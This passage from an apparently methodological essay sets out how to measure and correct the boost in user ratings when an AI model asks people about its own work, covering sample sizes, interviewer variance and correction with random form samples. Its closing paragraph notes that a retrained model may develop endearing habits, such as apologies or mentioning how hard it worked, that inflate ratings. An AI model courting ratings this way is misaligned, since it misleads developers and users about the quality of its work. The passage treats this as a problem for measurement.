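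If the third pattern appeared, the researchers would need to find out why people were kind when either chatbot asked. They could tell a random half of the participants, truthfully, that the other model's owner has no link to the assistant and won't pass on the answers. If the ratings those participants gave the other model then fell to the level of ratings on the form, people had probably been kind because they suspected a connection. If the ratings stayed high, people may soften criticism in any conversation.

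A study needs a much larger sample than most earlier experiments used to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level.

| Question | Size of effect, d | People per group | All six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the asker matter when the plan is flawed? | 0.2 | 394 | 2,364 |
| | 0.1 | 1,571 | 9,426 |
| Does the asker matter more when the plan is flawed than when it is sound? | 0.2 | about 785 | about 4,700 |
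| | 0.1 | about 3,140 | about 18,800 |

The last two rows are for an interaction, which is a difference between two differences. Its estimate combines the chance errors of four averages instead of two, so detecting an effect of the same size takes twice as many people per group. Interactions are also often smaller. If politeness raises ratings by 0.2 standard deviations for a flawed plan and 0.1 for a sound one, the interaction is only 0.1, and the study needs nearly 19,000 people.

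A sample of 1,571 people per group is large for a university laboratory but not for a product with millions of users. With that many people, the margin of error on the difference between two askers is about 0.07 standard deviations either way, so even a result of zero would be useful because it would rule out all but very small effects.

### More than one interviewer

With only one assistant and one outside model, researchers could mistake the effect of an interviewer's general manner for a self-evaluation effect. Suppose people give higher ratings whenever model A asks, whatever they are rating, because they find it charming. If they rate A's work 4.3 when A asks and 4.0 when model B asks, they will seem to be going easy on A because it is asking about its own work.

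Swapping the roles would expose the mistake. Suppose people also rate B's work 4.1 when A asks and 3.8 when B asks. Then A's rating is 0.3 higher when A asks about its own work, and B's is 0.3 lower when B does. The average self-evaluation effect is zero, and the whole difference comes from A's manner. Each model should therefore serve both as the assistant being judged and as the outsider.

Estimating interviewer variance takes more than two models. In a study that offers a pattern for this, Ivey and colleagues had five AI interviewers each question 30 people on each of three topics, using the same interview guides. All five ran on the same underlying model, so the researchers could compare instructions and software but not models. A fuller design would combine several models with several sets of instructions and randomly assign participants to the combinations.

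Five interviewers are too few to estimate the variance between interviewers reliably. If their effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate, however many people each one interviews. With 20 interviewers, it runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate. Those 20 need to differ in the ways that real products might, because 20 nearly identical prompts would understate the variance. Researchers could then calculate a design effect for AI interviewers instead of using the ρ measured for human interviewers.

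Using a variety of prompts also makes the estimate of the main effect more reliable. If the self-evaluation effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, a study with one prompt could easily find an effect of 0.2 when the average across prompts is 0.1. Averaging over 20 prompts reduces the standard error from this variation to about 0.02.

### Correcting a large dataset with a small one

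A company whose assistant already collects ratings could estimate the bias without replacing the whole system, by sending a small random sample of users to a form instead. Suppose 100,000 people who answer the assistant give an average rating of 4.20, and 2,000 people who get the form give 4.05. The estimated bias is 0.15, with a margin of error of about 0.04 if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.

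Subtracting 0.15 from 4.20 gives 4.05, which is the average from the form, so the 100,000 ratings don't improve the estimate of the overall score. They are useful when the company wants figures for many small groups, such as lawyers in Portugal, and can assume that the bias is about the same in all of them. It can then subtract 0.15 from each group's average.

The large dataset also helps if the 2,000 people give both ratings. Someone who is generous to the assistant is usually generous on the form, so the differences between the two ratings vary less than the ratings themselves. If the two ratings had a correlation of 0.8, the corrected average would be about as precise as one from 4,800 forms. But people remember their first rating and may repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide some of the bias. Asking for the ratings in random order, a few days apart, would reduce this problem,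 but some people wouldn't come back for the second one.

Preference data needs a separate correction for each kind of answer. In the earlier example of a warm and a plain assistant, bonuses of 0.5 and 0.1 points raised the worse, warm answer to 3.9 and the better, plain one to 3.8. Subtracting the average bonus of 0.3 from both gives 3.6 and 3.5, so the worse answer still scores higher. To restore the right order, the developer has to estimate the bonus separately for warm and plain answers. With 1,000 ratings from each asker for each kind of answer, the margin of error on each bonus is about 0.09. Covering 20 kinds of answer this way would take 40,000 ratings across the two askers.

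Subtracting the same amount from every rating cannot correct individual ratings. If two people both give four stars, one sincerely and one out of kindness, the subtraction makes the sincere rating wrong.

The correction can also fail because answers on the form can be biased too. If people who like the company rate it 0.2 points too high on the form and 0.35 too high in the chat, the sample will show only the difference of 0.15. If people fill in the form after the chat, the sample also won't detect any change the chat made to their opinions.

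Random selection doesn't help much if the people who respond are no longer a random group. Suppose 90% of users answer the assistant but only 30% fill in the form, most of them annoyed or delighted. The difference between the averages then reflects both politeness and who replied. The company can compare how the two groups used the product earlier, but they may also differ in ways it hasn't recorded.

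A correction also goes out of date when the model changes. A developer might measure how much apologies and thanks raise ratings, subtract that amount, and train a new model on the corrected ratings. The new model may have other endearing habits, such as mentioning how hard it worked, that were too rare in the first sample to measure. The developer would have to send a new random sample of users to the form after each major change to the model.
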